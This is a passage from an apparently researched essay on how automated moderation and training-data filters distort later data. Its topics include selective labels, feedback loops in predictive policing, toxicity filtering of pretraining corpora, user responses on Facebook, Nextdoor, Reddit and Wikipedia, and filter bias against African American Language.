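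*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) shows how this changes what a model estimates. The developer wants to estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of an outcome *Y* given the recorded features *X* of a case. A model trained on the observed cases instead estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), where *D* = 1 means that the decision-maker let the case through. A judge may notice things in court that are not in the data, so the two probabilities can differ for defendants with the same recorded features. A filter that decides from the text alone has no such extra information, so the two probabilities are equal for any text it publishes, but the second is undefined for any text it blocks.

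Statisticians often correct for uneven samples by giving more weight to the kinds of cases they seldom observe. This requires every kind to have some chance of being in the sample. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this requirement is rarely realistic under selective labels, because the cases that humans find easiest to reject never get a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only under a similar condition called strict overlap, which means that the chance of observing a label is above some minimum for every kind of case. A classifier that blocks all content scoring above a strict threshold violates this condition, because the blocked content has no chance of getting a label.

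Disagreement between decision-makers can help with part of the problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called contraction, which starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released. The model detains the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the share of its remaining defendants who fail to appear is then compared with the stricter judge's. Newspapers that run the same classifier with different thresholds offer a similar opportunity, though only for comments that at least one of them publishes. For example, a comment that scores 0.85 gets no labels on a site that blocks at 0.8, but it does on a site that blocks at 0.9.

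De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the shared judgement as the label for cases that practically everyone rejects. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and only investigated referrals have data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. A model trained only on investigated referrals gave fairly low risk scores to those that workers had confidently screened out, so the missing labels did little visible harm in the real data. The researchers then made a partly artificial version of the data in which workers investigated only the referrals they had been most likely to pick. In this version, the model did badly on referrals that workers had rightly rejected, and testing it on investigated referrals did not reveal the problem.

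The proposal assumes that consistent decisions are correct, which is reasonable for threats. But if moderators consistently misread friendly slang, the proposal would turn their mistake into training data, just as recording every block as a violation would.

### The runaway loop in predictive policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that when a system influences its own data, tiny differences can lead to extreme errors. They studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In their simplest model, balls in an urn represent recorded crimes, red for area A and black for area B. Each day, one officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. Each crime the officer discovers there adds another ball of the same colour.

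If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the visits. But the urn settles on a random share, with probabilities that depend only on how many balls of each colour it starts with. If it starts with one red and one black ball, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The officer's early discoveries determine where later visits go, and nobody can tell from the records that the areas have the same crime rate.

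If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of visits to B approaches 100% with certainty. To see why, let *n* be the number of balls for an area and λ its crime rate. The chance that the next new ball is red is

*n*_A λ_A / (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B).

If the record were accurate, new balls would be added in proportion to the crime rates alone. In the urn, they are added in proportion to each area's crime rate multiplied by the number of balls it already has, so B's small lead brings more visits and more discoveries, which increase the lead.

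This proof concerns the long run. If we ignore chance and follow the average growth of the two colours, the number of black balls must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of red to black balls halves. The ratio falls faster if the growth rates differ more or if balls are removed over time. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed each ball with a probability of 1% per round to imitate software that discards old records. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending the officer only to the first area, which should have received 56.7% of visits.

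Police also hear about crimes from residents, whose calls do not depend on patrols in this model. If these reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's discoveries, the paper's formula gives area B 53.6% of visits in the example with rates of 10% and 11%. The correct share is 52.4%. Reports remove most, but not all, of the error in this case.

To correct the rest, Ensign and colleagues discard discoveries in proportion to how often the police visit an area. If the police spend 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and the crime rate is 10% in both, the records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves nine for each. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball after a discovery and adding a new one only if the two draws differ in colour.

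The correction changes only the input, so it also works with software whose inner workings are secret. Ensign and colleagues tested it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system. The uncorrected predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it, still with a lot of noise. The researchers warn that the correction may fail if the rate at which police discover crimes does not track the true crime rate.

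### From patrols to moderation

The urn model fits moderation best where past records decide what moderators look at. If a classifier sends moderators mostly to the forum section with the most recorded violations, they will find more violations there partly because they look there more. The next version will then score that section as worse. The developer can apply the correction here too, weighting each reviewed comment by the inverse of its chance of review, so that a comment with a 50% chance counts twice and one with a 1% chance counts 100 times.

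Unlike a police patrol, which adds records about an area, automatic blocking prevents a kind of comment from being labeled. A wrong score therefore tends to stay unchanged, as in the forum example, unless the site records its blocks as violations. Residents can report a crime where there are no police, but readers can't report that a blocked comment was acceptable, because they never saw it.

Reweighting also fails for blocked comments. They have no chance of getting a label, so there is nothing to reweight. In the basic urn, by contrast, each area keeps its original balls, so the officer always has some chance of visiting it. A site can create a similar chance by randomly releasing some flagged items, a remedy that a later section examines.

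### When a kind of content disappears

Losing all labels for some content also undermines the most encouraging result about retraining, which is that it eventually recovers the order in which raters would independently rank content. Hardt's proof assumes that every kind of content keeps occurring. The training objective multiplies the loss on each kind by how often it occurs, so a kind that never occurs adds nothing to the objective, and training doesn't determine its score. The penalty δ on large scores doesn't determine it either, because it too is averaged over the content that occurs.

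A strict filter can stop the theorem from applying to a classifier, even if people keep writing what the filter blocks, because the blocked comments no longer appear in the labelled data. This is an inference from the assumption; Hardt does not prove a theorem about what happens when some content disappears.

In the earlier calculation, the score for the comment about the city budget fell from 0.74 to 0.43 over 22 rounds, close to the raters' own 0.40. Suppose that only published comments go to raters. With a threshold of 0.8, the site still publishes the comment and the calculation holds. With a threshold of 0.7, the site blocks the comment in the first round, and if the classifier keeps old scores when it gets no new data, the score stays at 0.74. Any other score above 0.7 would also persist. A developer who checked for stability by collecting new data and retraining would find nothing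 wrong with these scores.

Actual classifiers use the same weights for all texts instead of storing a separate score for each kind of comment, so labels for published comments also shift the scores of blocked ones. This shift might bring a wrongly blocked comment back below the threshold, where it would get labels again, or push its score higher, and Hardt's theorem guarantees neither outcome.

Hardt extends the theory to language models that learn partly from their own output. The extension similarly requires that every relevant context, meaning the words before the one to be predicted, still appear in the training data. A filter on training text can break this condition too.

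### Models pretrained on filtered text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured what a language model loses when a filter removes toxic text from its training data. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of documents in C4, a public collection of English web pages from 2019. For each of several thresholds, they removed every document that scored higher and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They also tried removing the documents with the lowest toxicity scores instead.

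They then trained every model further on the same labelled examples of offensive and hateful language and tested how well it recognised new ones, so any systematic difference should come from pretraining. The table gives the average change over four test sets and the score on the hardest of them, the fourth round of DynaHate, which was designed to be difficult for classifiers. The last column shows how much toxic text the models generated, relative to the model pretrained on all the data.

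| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognising toxicity, average change | DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic output, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| toxicity above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | 82.8 | −23.8% |
| toxicity above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | 81.9 | −35.0% |
| toxicity above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | 75.6 | −52.1% |
| toxicity below 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4% | 85.7 | +15.6% |

Stricter toxicity filters made the models write less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it. Under the strictest filter, the recognition score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Smaller differences are weak evidence, because Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for models trained on unfiltered C4, and these differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. The decline also appeared on the Pile, a second text collection, where the strictest filter lowered average recognition by 2.7%.

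The models' results evidently depended more on what the filter removed than on how much. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4, while a quality filter, which removed documents that did not resemble books or Wikipedia, took out 54% and still raised average recognition by 1.8%. The figures for toxic output need more caution, because Longpre and colleagues measured it with Perspective API, the same classifier that had selected the training text.

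All the models later received labelled toxic examples, so they did not lack labels, but under the strictest filter those examples did not make up for the missing text. A moderation classifier built on a model trained under that filter would presumably miss more hate speech, although the experiment did not use such a classifier as a filter. The models were small, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in the much larger ones that companies use today.

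Longpre and colleagues recommend removing the least toxic text from the training data of models meant to recognise toxic language. This would be bad advice for a chatbot, since the model trained that way also wrote the most toxic text. A company that uses one pretrained model for both chat and moderation has to compromise.

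## How people change what they post under automated moderation

Most of the calculations so far assume that people keep writing the same comments after a filter starts blocking some of them. Field studies on Facebook, Nextdoor, Reddit and Wikipedia test this assumption. They examine how a deployed filter affects the text and labels that people then produce, which is the human part of the distribution map, but none follows that text into a training set.

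Writers can respond to a filter by complying, posting nothing, leaving, or disguising what they write. The earlier example had 1,000 comments, 300 of which contained an insult, and a filter that stopped 80% of those 300 and 5% of the rest. Suppose 200 of the 300 people who wrote insults now change their behaviour, and the filter stops only 5% of disguised insults.

| What the 200 people do | Comments blocked | Comments published | Insults among published comments |
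|---|---|---|---|
| carry on as before | 275 | 725 | 8% |
| leave out the insult | 125 | 875 | 2% |
| stop commenting | 115 | 685 | 3% |
| disguise the insult | 125 | 875 | 24% |

Counting only blocked comments doesn't show whether people are writing more politely or disguising rude comments, because the site blocks 125 comments in both cases. The text a crawler would copy from the site, however, would be very different.

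Automated decisions are common enough for these responses to matter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content, and the European Commission collects these statements in a public database. It lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Many of the decisions have little to do with how people talk, since unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information are among the three most reported violations. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) found that the vast majority of 439 million decisions on eight of the largest platforms were automated. The database doesn't show what users did after a decision.

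### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

The best evidence on how writers react to a classifier comes from Facebook. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million public comments that adults in the US posted in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. The company's classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless readers chose to display all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment without leaving any sign of it for other readers, and sent the writer a warning. It also suspended writers for a day if they had already broken the rules recently.

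Regression discontinuity can test whether deleting a comment changes how its writer behaves later. It compares people whose comments scored just above Facebook's deletion threshold with people whose comments scored just below it. The comments in the two groups are nearly the same, and writers can hardly control which side they land on, so if later behaviour differs sharply between the groups, the deletion probably caused the difference. Comparing everyone whose comments were deleted with everybody else would be misleading, because people whose comments are deleted write more threats to begin with.

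The threshold did not settle every case. Facebook deleted some lower-scoring comments after users reported them, and other systems protected some higher-scoring ones. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in deletions:

effect of deletion = (average outcome just above − average outcome just below) / (share deleted just above − share deleted just below).

For example, suppose Facebook deletes 80% of comments just above the threshold and 30% of those just below, and writers just above it have an average of 0.05 fewer comments removed in the following week than writers just below. Dividing 0.05 by the 0.5 difference in deletion rates gives the estimated effect of a deletion, which is 0.1 fewer removals. The study used comments that scored within 0.05 of the threshold and gave more weight to the closest ones.

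First-time offenders whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold made an average of 13 comments or posts in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 of their comments. Deletion reduced the number of comments and posts by 4.6, or about a third, and the number of hidden or deleted comments by 0.12, or about half. Over 28 days, the estimated reductions were only 2.0 for comments and posts and 0.19 for hidden or deleted comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The lack of an effect on commenting is less certain, because the margin of error for the 28-day estimate runs from 10 fewer comments or posts to 6 more.

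Deletion also affected other people in the thread. Among threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, those just below the threshold averaged 28 later comments and 1.5 interventions. Deletion reduced these by 13 comments and 0.95 interventions, or by 7.4 and 0.88 when the person whose comment was deleted is excluded. The other participants had received no warning, so a likely explanation is that they no longer had a comment to get angry at or reply to. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether deletion had an effect.

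When Facebook deletes one comment in a short thread, a crawler collects about 14 fewer comments, the deleted one and 13 that people would otherwise have written. Facebook would have hidden or deleted only about one of those 13, so the classifier would have accepted most of the missing text.

Hiding comments had no significant effect on writers or threads. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding. Deletion might have a larger effect compared with doing nothing. The results apply only to comments near the thresholds.

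The study also measures compliance by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, which can't distinguish people who stop making threats from people who learn to word them so that the classifier misses them. The two rows with 125 blocked comments in the invented example show these two cases. The drop among other participants is easier to accept as a real change, because they never learned that anything had been deleted and so had no reason to disguise their wording.

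### When the filter works silently

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials of silent filtering on Nextdoor, a social network on which neighbours use their real names. Each trial included 100,000 members. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a classifier had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. This was often too late, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Perspective API scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and Nextdoor hid those scoring 0.70 or above from half the members. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

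Neither trial found a change in how often members visited, how much they read or how much they wrote, including the number of offensive posts and comments. Grüning and Katsaros attribute this to secrecy, because people did not know that a silent filter had acted, whereas Facebook warned the writers of deleted comments. Other research supports this explanation. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), people who were prompted to reconsider an offensive tweet wrote fewer of them in future, and explaining a removal improved later behaviour.

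However, the Nextdoor trials are weak evidence about how writers respond to having their posts filtered, because the site assigned the filter to readers. Somebody who wrote offensive posts lost about as many readers whichever group they were in. The trials instead tested whether people write differently when they see less offensive content, as they might if they inferred the descriptive norm from their feed. But the filter barely changed what people saw. In the second trial's control group, only about one in 1,700 post views was of an offensive post, so removing nearly all of these made little difference to the feed. That trial could also have missed a real change in what people wrote. The smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.02 standard deviations, which for offensive comments is about half the average number per member.

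When a filter is silent, a reasonable first estimate of its effect on the data can assume that people keep posting as before. Silent filters may become less common in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify writers whose content they remove or demote. More writers would then know what a classifier blocks and might change what they post, so the same classifier with the same threshold could produce different data.

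### Silence and departure

On Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, many removals come with a public explanation. For *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million such moderation messages from 2021 to 2025 and compared what the recipients posted before and after. They estimated each recipient's probability of self-censorship from the change in how much they posted, and their probability of resistance from the rate of further removals. They counted anyone unlikely to have done either as probably compliant.

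People's average probability of self-censorship was 0.07 lower after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 0.085 lower than after one from the moderation team's shared account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a bot's message seems less like a personal judgement.

But bots and humans mostly dealt with different problems. More than half of the bots' messages concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or had too few points, and only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7% for team accounts. The gap in compliance also appeared within each type of violation, but the data are observational, so other differences could explain it. The study identified bots by their usernames, and many probably applied simple rules without any classifier. It also counted people as compliant if they kept posting but had learned to avoid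 detection.

More people leave a site when it bans a whole community. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) followed nearly 34,000 users after Reddit banned many communities in 2020. About 16% of them left the site, and those who stayed became 4% less toxic on average, although a small group became much more toxic. Top contributors often left, according to *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), so the site may have lost more text than the number of departures suggests. The company, not a classifier, decided on these bans, but they show that a site's average tone can change partly because different people are writing there.

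Wikipedia has the longest record of people leaving after automated rejection. Active editors on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and fell to under 35,000 in 2012, according to *Beyond opening up the black box* (2017). To test whether newcomers had become worse, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues had raters judge the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year without seeing the dates (*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, 2012). From 2006 on, the share who were at least trying to help stayed around 80%.

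But between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these good-faith newcomers who had an edit from their first session reverted (undone by another editor) rose from 6% to 18%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 26% to 12%.

At the same time, Wikipedia's volunteers were automating the work. ClueBot NG, a later program that uses machine learning, reverted more than 40,000 edits a month as vandalism, typically within five seconds. Other tools left the decision to a person but made it quick. Huggle, for example, queues suspicious edits and lets an editor reject each with one click. By 2010, tools accounted for 40% of the reverts that good-faith newcomers received.

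In a regression on 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, a revert in the first session roughly halved the odds of staying, and a revert made with a tool halved them again. Among good-faith newcomers, any revert cut the odds by about 40%. The estimated additional effect of a tool was larger, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been close to zero. The tools may do more damage because their users explain less. In 2010, when new editors tried to discuss a revert on the article's talk page, people who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time, and Huggle users 7%. Bots never replied to the 918 newcomers who tried to talk to them.

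Reverts can explain only part of the drop in retention between 2006 and 2007. If all the additional 12% of newcomers who had an edit reverted left, and a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, reverts would account for about 3 of the 14 percentage points. Tools explain even less of the drop, because they made almost none of these reverts in 2006. Deleted articles and increasingly complicated rules probably contributed, and the regression also showed a decline over the years that rejection didn't account for. Retention has been hard to improve since then. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) describes a trial with 244,060 people on 27 Wikipedias. A homepage with suggested tasks for newcomers slightly raised the number who made a first edit, but not the number who stayed.

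People can also stop posting even though no filter has blocked them. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, use a mathematical model to show how this could happen. Readers in the model dislike both toxic posts and posts from the opposing political side. When a site removes toxic posts, the remaining posts get more readers. If 70% of users belong to the majority, about seven of every ten additional readers of a polite minority post are opponents. A minority writer can therefore expect more hostile reactions and may stop posting, while majority writers are encouraged to post more. The result depends on strong mutual dislike and unequal groups, and nobody has tested it in the field. If it holds, even a classifier that makes no errors and treats both sides alike would leave the minority underrepresented in the text that later models learn from.

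Average toxicity can be the same whether moderation leads people to follow the rules or to stop posting, but when they stop, the site also loses everything else they would have written. For example, if a Wikipedia newcomer leaves after one bad edit, the site loses every good edit they might have made later. Reweighting the remaining text can make up for this loss only if similar people still write on the site.

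### Coded spelling and vocabulary

Some people keep their message but change its form. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) cites research showing that TikTok users replaced words with similar-sounding ones, emojis, or spellings that contain digits and symbols to get past automated moderation. People also use this way of writing, known as algospeak, for ordinary topics that break no rules but that they expect a filter to misjudge.

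Disguising a text makes it harder to understand as well as harder to detect. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with 700 examples of Covid misinformation in English, reworded to five levels of disguise. As the disguise became heavier, seven language models detected fewer of the examples and also interpreted the reworded terms less accurately. The experiment had no human readers, who may understand coded terms that the models don't recognize. Still, the results suggest that a writer who wants strangers to understand a comment can't disguise it too much.

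No one knows how much of this language ends up in training data. The amount probably varies by site, because to evade a filter, writers have to know or guess what it looks for. On Wikipedia, the developers of the classifier that flags bad edits think it very unlikely that many people craft edits to evade it.

Coded wording passes the filter, so the crawler collects it. A language model trained on this text learns the coded words from context and may learn them as a normal way to talk about a subject. A classifier trained on older labels becomes less accurate because familiar meanings now appear in unfamiliar words. If the developer retrains it to recognise the code, writers have a reason to change the code again. In terms of the earlier theory, the signal for each meaning may stay stable, but the texts that carry that meaning keep changing.

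### Moderators who follow the flag

A score can also influence the people who make the final decision. On Wikipedia, a tool called RCFilters flags recent edits in colour when ORES, a machine-learning system, scores them above certain thresholds, and editors then decide whether to revert them. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) compares edits just above and just below these thresholds on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020, using the same kind of method as the Facebook study.

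The flags made edits much more likely to be reverted. An edit just below the threshold for "maybe damaging" had about a 6% chance of being reverted within 48 hours, compared with about 17% for one just above it. At the threshold for "likely damaging", the chance rose from about 25% to 47%. It rose less, from about 73% to 80%, at the threshold for "very likely damaging", where bots on some editions also reverted edits automatically.

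The effect depended on who made the edit. Wikipedia shows whether editors have registered an account and whether registered editors have created a user page, and moderators tend to be suspicious of editors who lack an account or a user page.

| Editor | Flag | Reverted just below threshold | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | maybe damaging | 4.6% | 14.3% |
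| Unregistered | likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered, no user page | maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, moderators reverted unregistered editors two to three times as often as registered editors with similar scores. With a flag, the rates were much closer, mainly because moderators reverted registered editors more often. But the flag widened the gap between registered editors with and without user pages. TeBlunthuis and colleagues could not determine why. Moderators may never have been especially suspicious of editors without user pages, in which case the flag had no such unfairness to correct and only passed on the classifier's bias.

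These jumps may have occurred because flags drew moderators' attention to bad edits they would otherwise have missed, not because moderators deferred to the score. If moderators had followed the flags blindly, third editors should have restored more of the reverted edits. Among reverts of unregistered editors' edits, the share undone this way instead fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.1% to 2.8%. This is only weak evidence against blind deference, because the third editor may have seen the same flag and trusted it.

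The distinction affects how good the decisions are, but in both cases a classifier trained on reverts would learn from the flag. Edits just above the "maybe damaging" threshold are almost identical to those just below it, yet they would look three times as harmful in the training data. This comparison is the closest there is to a field measurement of β, Hardt's measure of how far raters defer to the score, but it gives no value for β because it measures the response to a flag rather than to the score itself. It does show that outcomes can jump at a cutoff, which can keep a classifier from stabilizing as it is retrained.

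ORES avoided part of this problem. Its developers trained it on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them, and on edits by established editors, which they assumed to be good. They did not use reverts prompted by its own flags. Developers who use moderation logs as labels, as Jigsaw did with the *New York Times* comments, still have this problem if the moderators saw a score.

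The flags also change the article text. A reverted edit stays in Wikipedia's history, but a crawler that copies only the current article won't collect it. Two edits of the same quality can therefore have very different chances of reaching a training set because one scored 0.01 higher.

### When following the rules distorts the data

Moderation is meant to bring people's behaviour closer to the rules. If Facebook users make fewer threats after a warning, the site is safer, and a model trained on its comments learns from a community that really does threaten people less. If a filter only hid the threats, the data would misrepresent what people write. On this reading, compliance makes the data a more accurate record of the descriptive norm.

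A drop in recorded violations is evidence of better behavior only if the classifier is right. If it wrongly deletes friendly slang and warns the writers, some will avoid the slang, and the site will record fewer violations, just as it would if they had stopped making threats. The Facebook study measures later interventions but included no human review of whether the deletions were correct, so its results cannot distinguish the two cases. Facebook acknowledges in its policy that people often threaten violence without meaning it. A classifier will sometimes mistake these posts for real threats.

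The European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years after users challenged them. This would be about one decision in 300 if platforms had filed statements at the rate in the database for the whole two years. The true error rate is unknown and could be much higher, because many people don't appeal, and people who have quietly changed their wording have nothing to appeal.

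The effects of a mistaken filter are also harder to undo when people comply with it than when it blocks their comments. Checking a sample of blocked comments can reveal that the filter wrongly blocks friendly slang, but only while people still write it. Once they stop, the slang is missing from the data even before filtering, so there are no examples to sample.

The second difficulty is that the rule itself may be contested. Halfaker and colleagues judged that reverts of good-faith newcomers on Wikipedia mostly came from misunderstandings of the community's norms. Some of these edits would have been worth improving, but the tools only let editors accept or reject them. The newcomers who left also lost the chance to argue for different rules. Wikipedia accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 editors proposed only 16 a year. Changes to existing policies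 were more likely to be rejected if they came from newer editors. The remaining editors may well have agreed with the rules more than earlier editors did, partly because people who disagreed had left. A classifier trained on their judgements would learn standards that earlier rejections had helped to shape.

Whether a change in what people post is an improvement can depend on the kind of content. The case for calling it an improvement is more convincing for direct threats, where the rule has broad support and the wording is often plain. It is least convincing for dialect, reclaimed slurs and rough humour, where raters disagree and classifiers make more mistakes. If a classifier gives one dialect higher toxicity scores than another, speakers of the first dialect have to change more of their ordinary language to get the same treatment.

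## Whose writing training-data filters remove

A training-data filter can delete one group's writing more often than another's, and because it works on text that already exists, writers can't adapt to it. The best-documented case is African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. Speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home", and use "be" for something habitual, as in "he be driving". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 12 public text collections intended for training language models. Their results concern how a single round of filtering changes the training set.

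### African American Language in web text

Deas and colleagues found the documents with a classifier that an earlier team had built from tweets. It estimates how likely a text is to be in African American Language, in the mainstream English of white Americans, or in another variety. African American Language was the most likely variety for 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, a collection with little filtering, and for 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers used a classifier to select pages for their educational value.

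The two collections differ in their web crawls and how duplicates were removed, as well as in their filters. FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, is a closer match. Its share is about 0.03%, roughly 30 times the share in FineWeb-Edu, although this estimate relies on a small sample.

C4, the collection that Longpre and colleagues filtered by toxicity, allows a cleaner comparison because it also exists in a version without its blocklist filter. For the standard version, its makers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of sexual terms, slurs and other vulgar words. This reduced the number of documents classed as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, compared with only about 8% of all documents. The share of documents classed as African American Language therefore fell by about a third, from 0.113% to 0.077%.

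Unlike an acceptability classifier, a blocklist gives no score and ignores context, so it deletes a page that quotes a slur to criticise it. Blocklist filtering also changed which features of African American Language are common in C4. Sentences without a form of "to be" were the most frequent feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that this change could affect speakers from some regions and social classes more than others.

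All these counts depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 documents. They recognised African American Language in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on the classifier's score, and least often at the highest scores. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and artists' names. The annotators saw only documents with a score of at least 0.5, and about four-fifths of the 280,604 documents score lower. The blocklist may have removed more than 37% of the genuine documents, because the annotators recognised the variety more often in pages it had deleted than in pages it had kept.

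The text left in C4 is a poor guide to how people talk. About 12% of the remaining documents share phrases with hip hop lyrics. Annotators thought that 51% of the texts they recognised as African American Language were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the language on social media. The blocklist did remove many texts that the annotators found stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to write, although they seldom agreed on which texts these were.

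### Sixteen automated filters

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 model-based filters, including language detectors, a toxicity classifier, classifiers trained to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or books, and language models that rate a page's quality. Each filter scored equal numbers of documents in African American Language and mainstream English from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average.

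The share of each group's writing that a filter removes depends on the filter's threshold as well as on these averages. Suppose that the scores of both groups follow a bell curve, and that the average for African American Language is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A filter that keeps half of the mainstream documents will keep 38% of those in African American Language, which are then about three-quarters as likely to be kept. A filter that keeps only the top 1% of the mainstream documents will keep 0.43% of those in African American Language, which are then less than half as likely to be kept. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) notes a filter this strict in the collection DCLM-Baseline, which keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

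The test used documents to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, but the annotators confirmed only 23% to 31% of such documents in C4. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the test partly measured how filters score lists of rappers' names. The test is still evidence that the filters treat the two sets of web pages differently, but it is weaker evidence that dialect is the reason.

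In a second test, the researchers used interview transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics that they knew contained African American Language or something close to it. Most filters gave higher scores to the transcripts, which are closest to everyday speech. Such transcripts are rare on the web, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects the representation of African American Language more than filtering does. The figures for RedPajama-v2 fit this view, since African American Language makes up a tiny share of the data even with little filtering.

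### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Filters can also favour some places and social classes. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a quality filter to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web pages. The popular pages were those linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so the filter's standard of quality depended partly on what Reddit users approved of.

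Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 of the schools, each of the following went with an increase of one percentage point in the average score:

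- a county population that is 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high

The regression predicts that a school in a fully urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost an eighth as much. But the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and it doesn't control for the students' topics, which affect the filter's scores a lot. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

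The higher scores are harder to defend because they do not reliably go to more accurate or better writing. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news sites. Across 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' grade did.

A filter can have such effects without assessing language at all. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied one that keeps an image if a model classifies its caption as a match. Among 11,000 images with a single face, software classified 41% of the faces as female before filtering and 38% afterwards, so the filter removed a larger share of images from the group that was already smaller.

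### Why toxicity scores differ between groups

Toxicity classifiers often give higher scores to African American Language. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier trained on labeled comments that Jigsaw published. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 tweets in African American Language and 0.15 for 10,000 in mainstream English. The average score for identity hate was almost nine times as high for the African American Language tweets. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and took the dialect labels from an automated classifier. The two sets also differ in topic, so the figures don't isolate the effect of dialect.

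Changing only the identity term in a sentence makes its effect easier to isolate. In one of Ghimire's examples, a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scores 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man scores 0.90. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would delete only the second.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of this bias. First, raters who don't know African American Language often mistake harmless comments for toxic ones. Second, a lot of abuse targets minorities, so the names of these groups are common in toxic comments. If 300 of 1,000 comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, compared with 50 of 1,000 other comments, a classifier that looks only at this word will score the first group 0.30 and the second 0.05, even if every label is correct. A good classifier also uses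 the rest of the comment, but the word can still raise the scores of harmless comments.

If raters misjudge a dialect on their own, their mistake is part of the stable signal in Hardt's theory, and retraining will preserve it.

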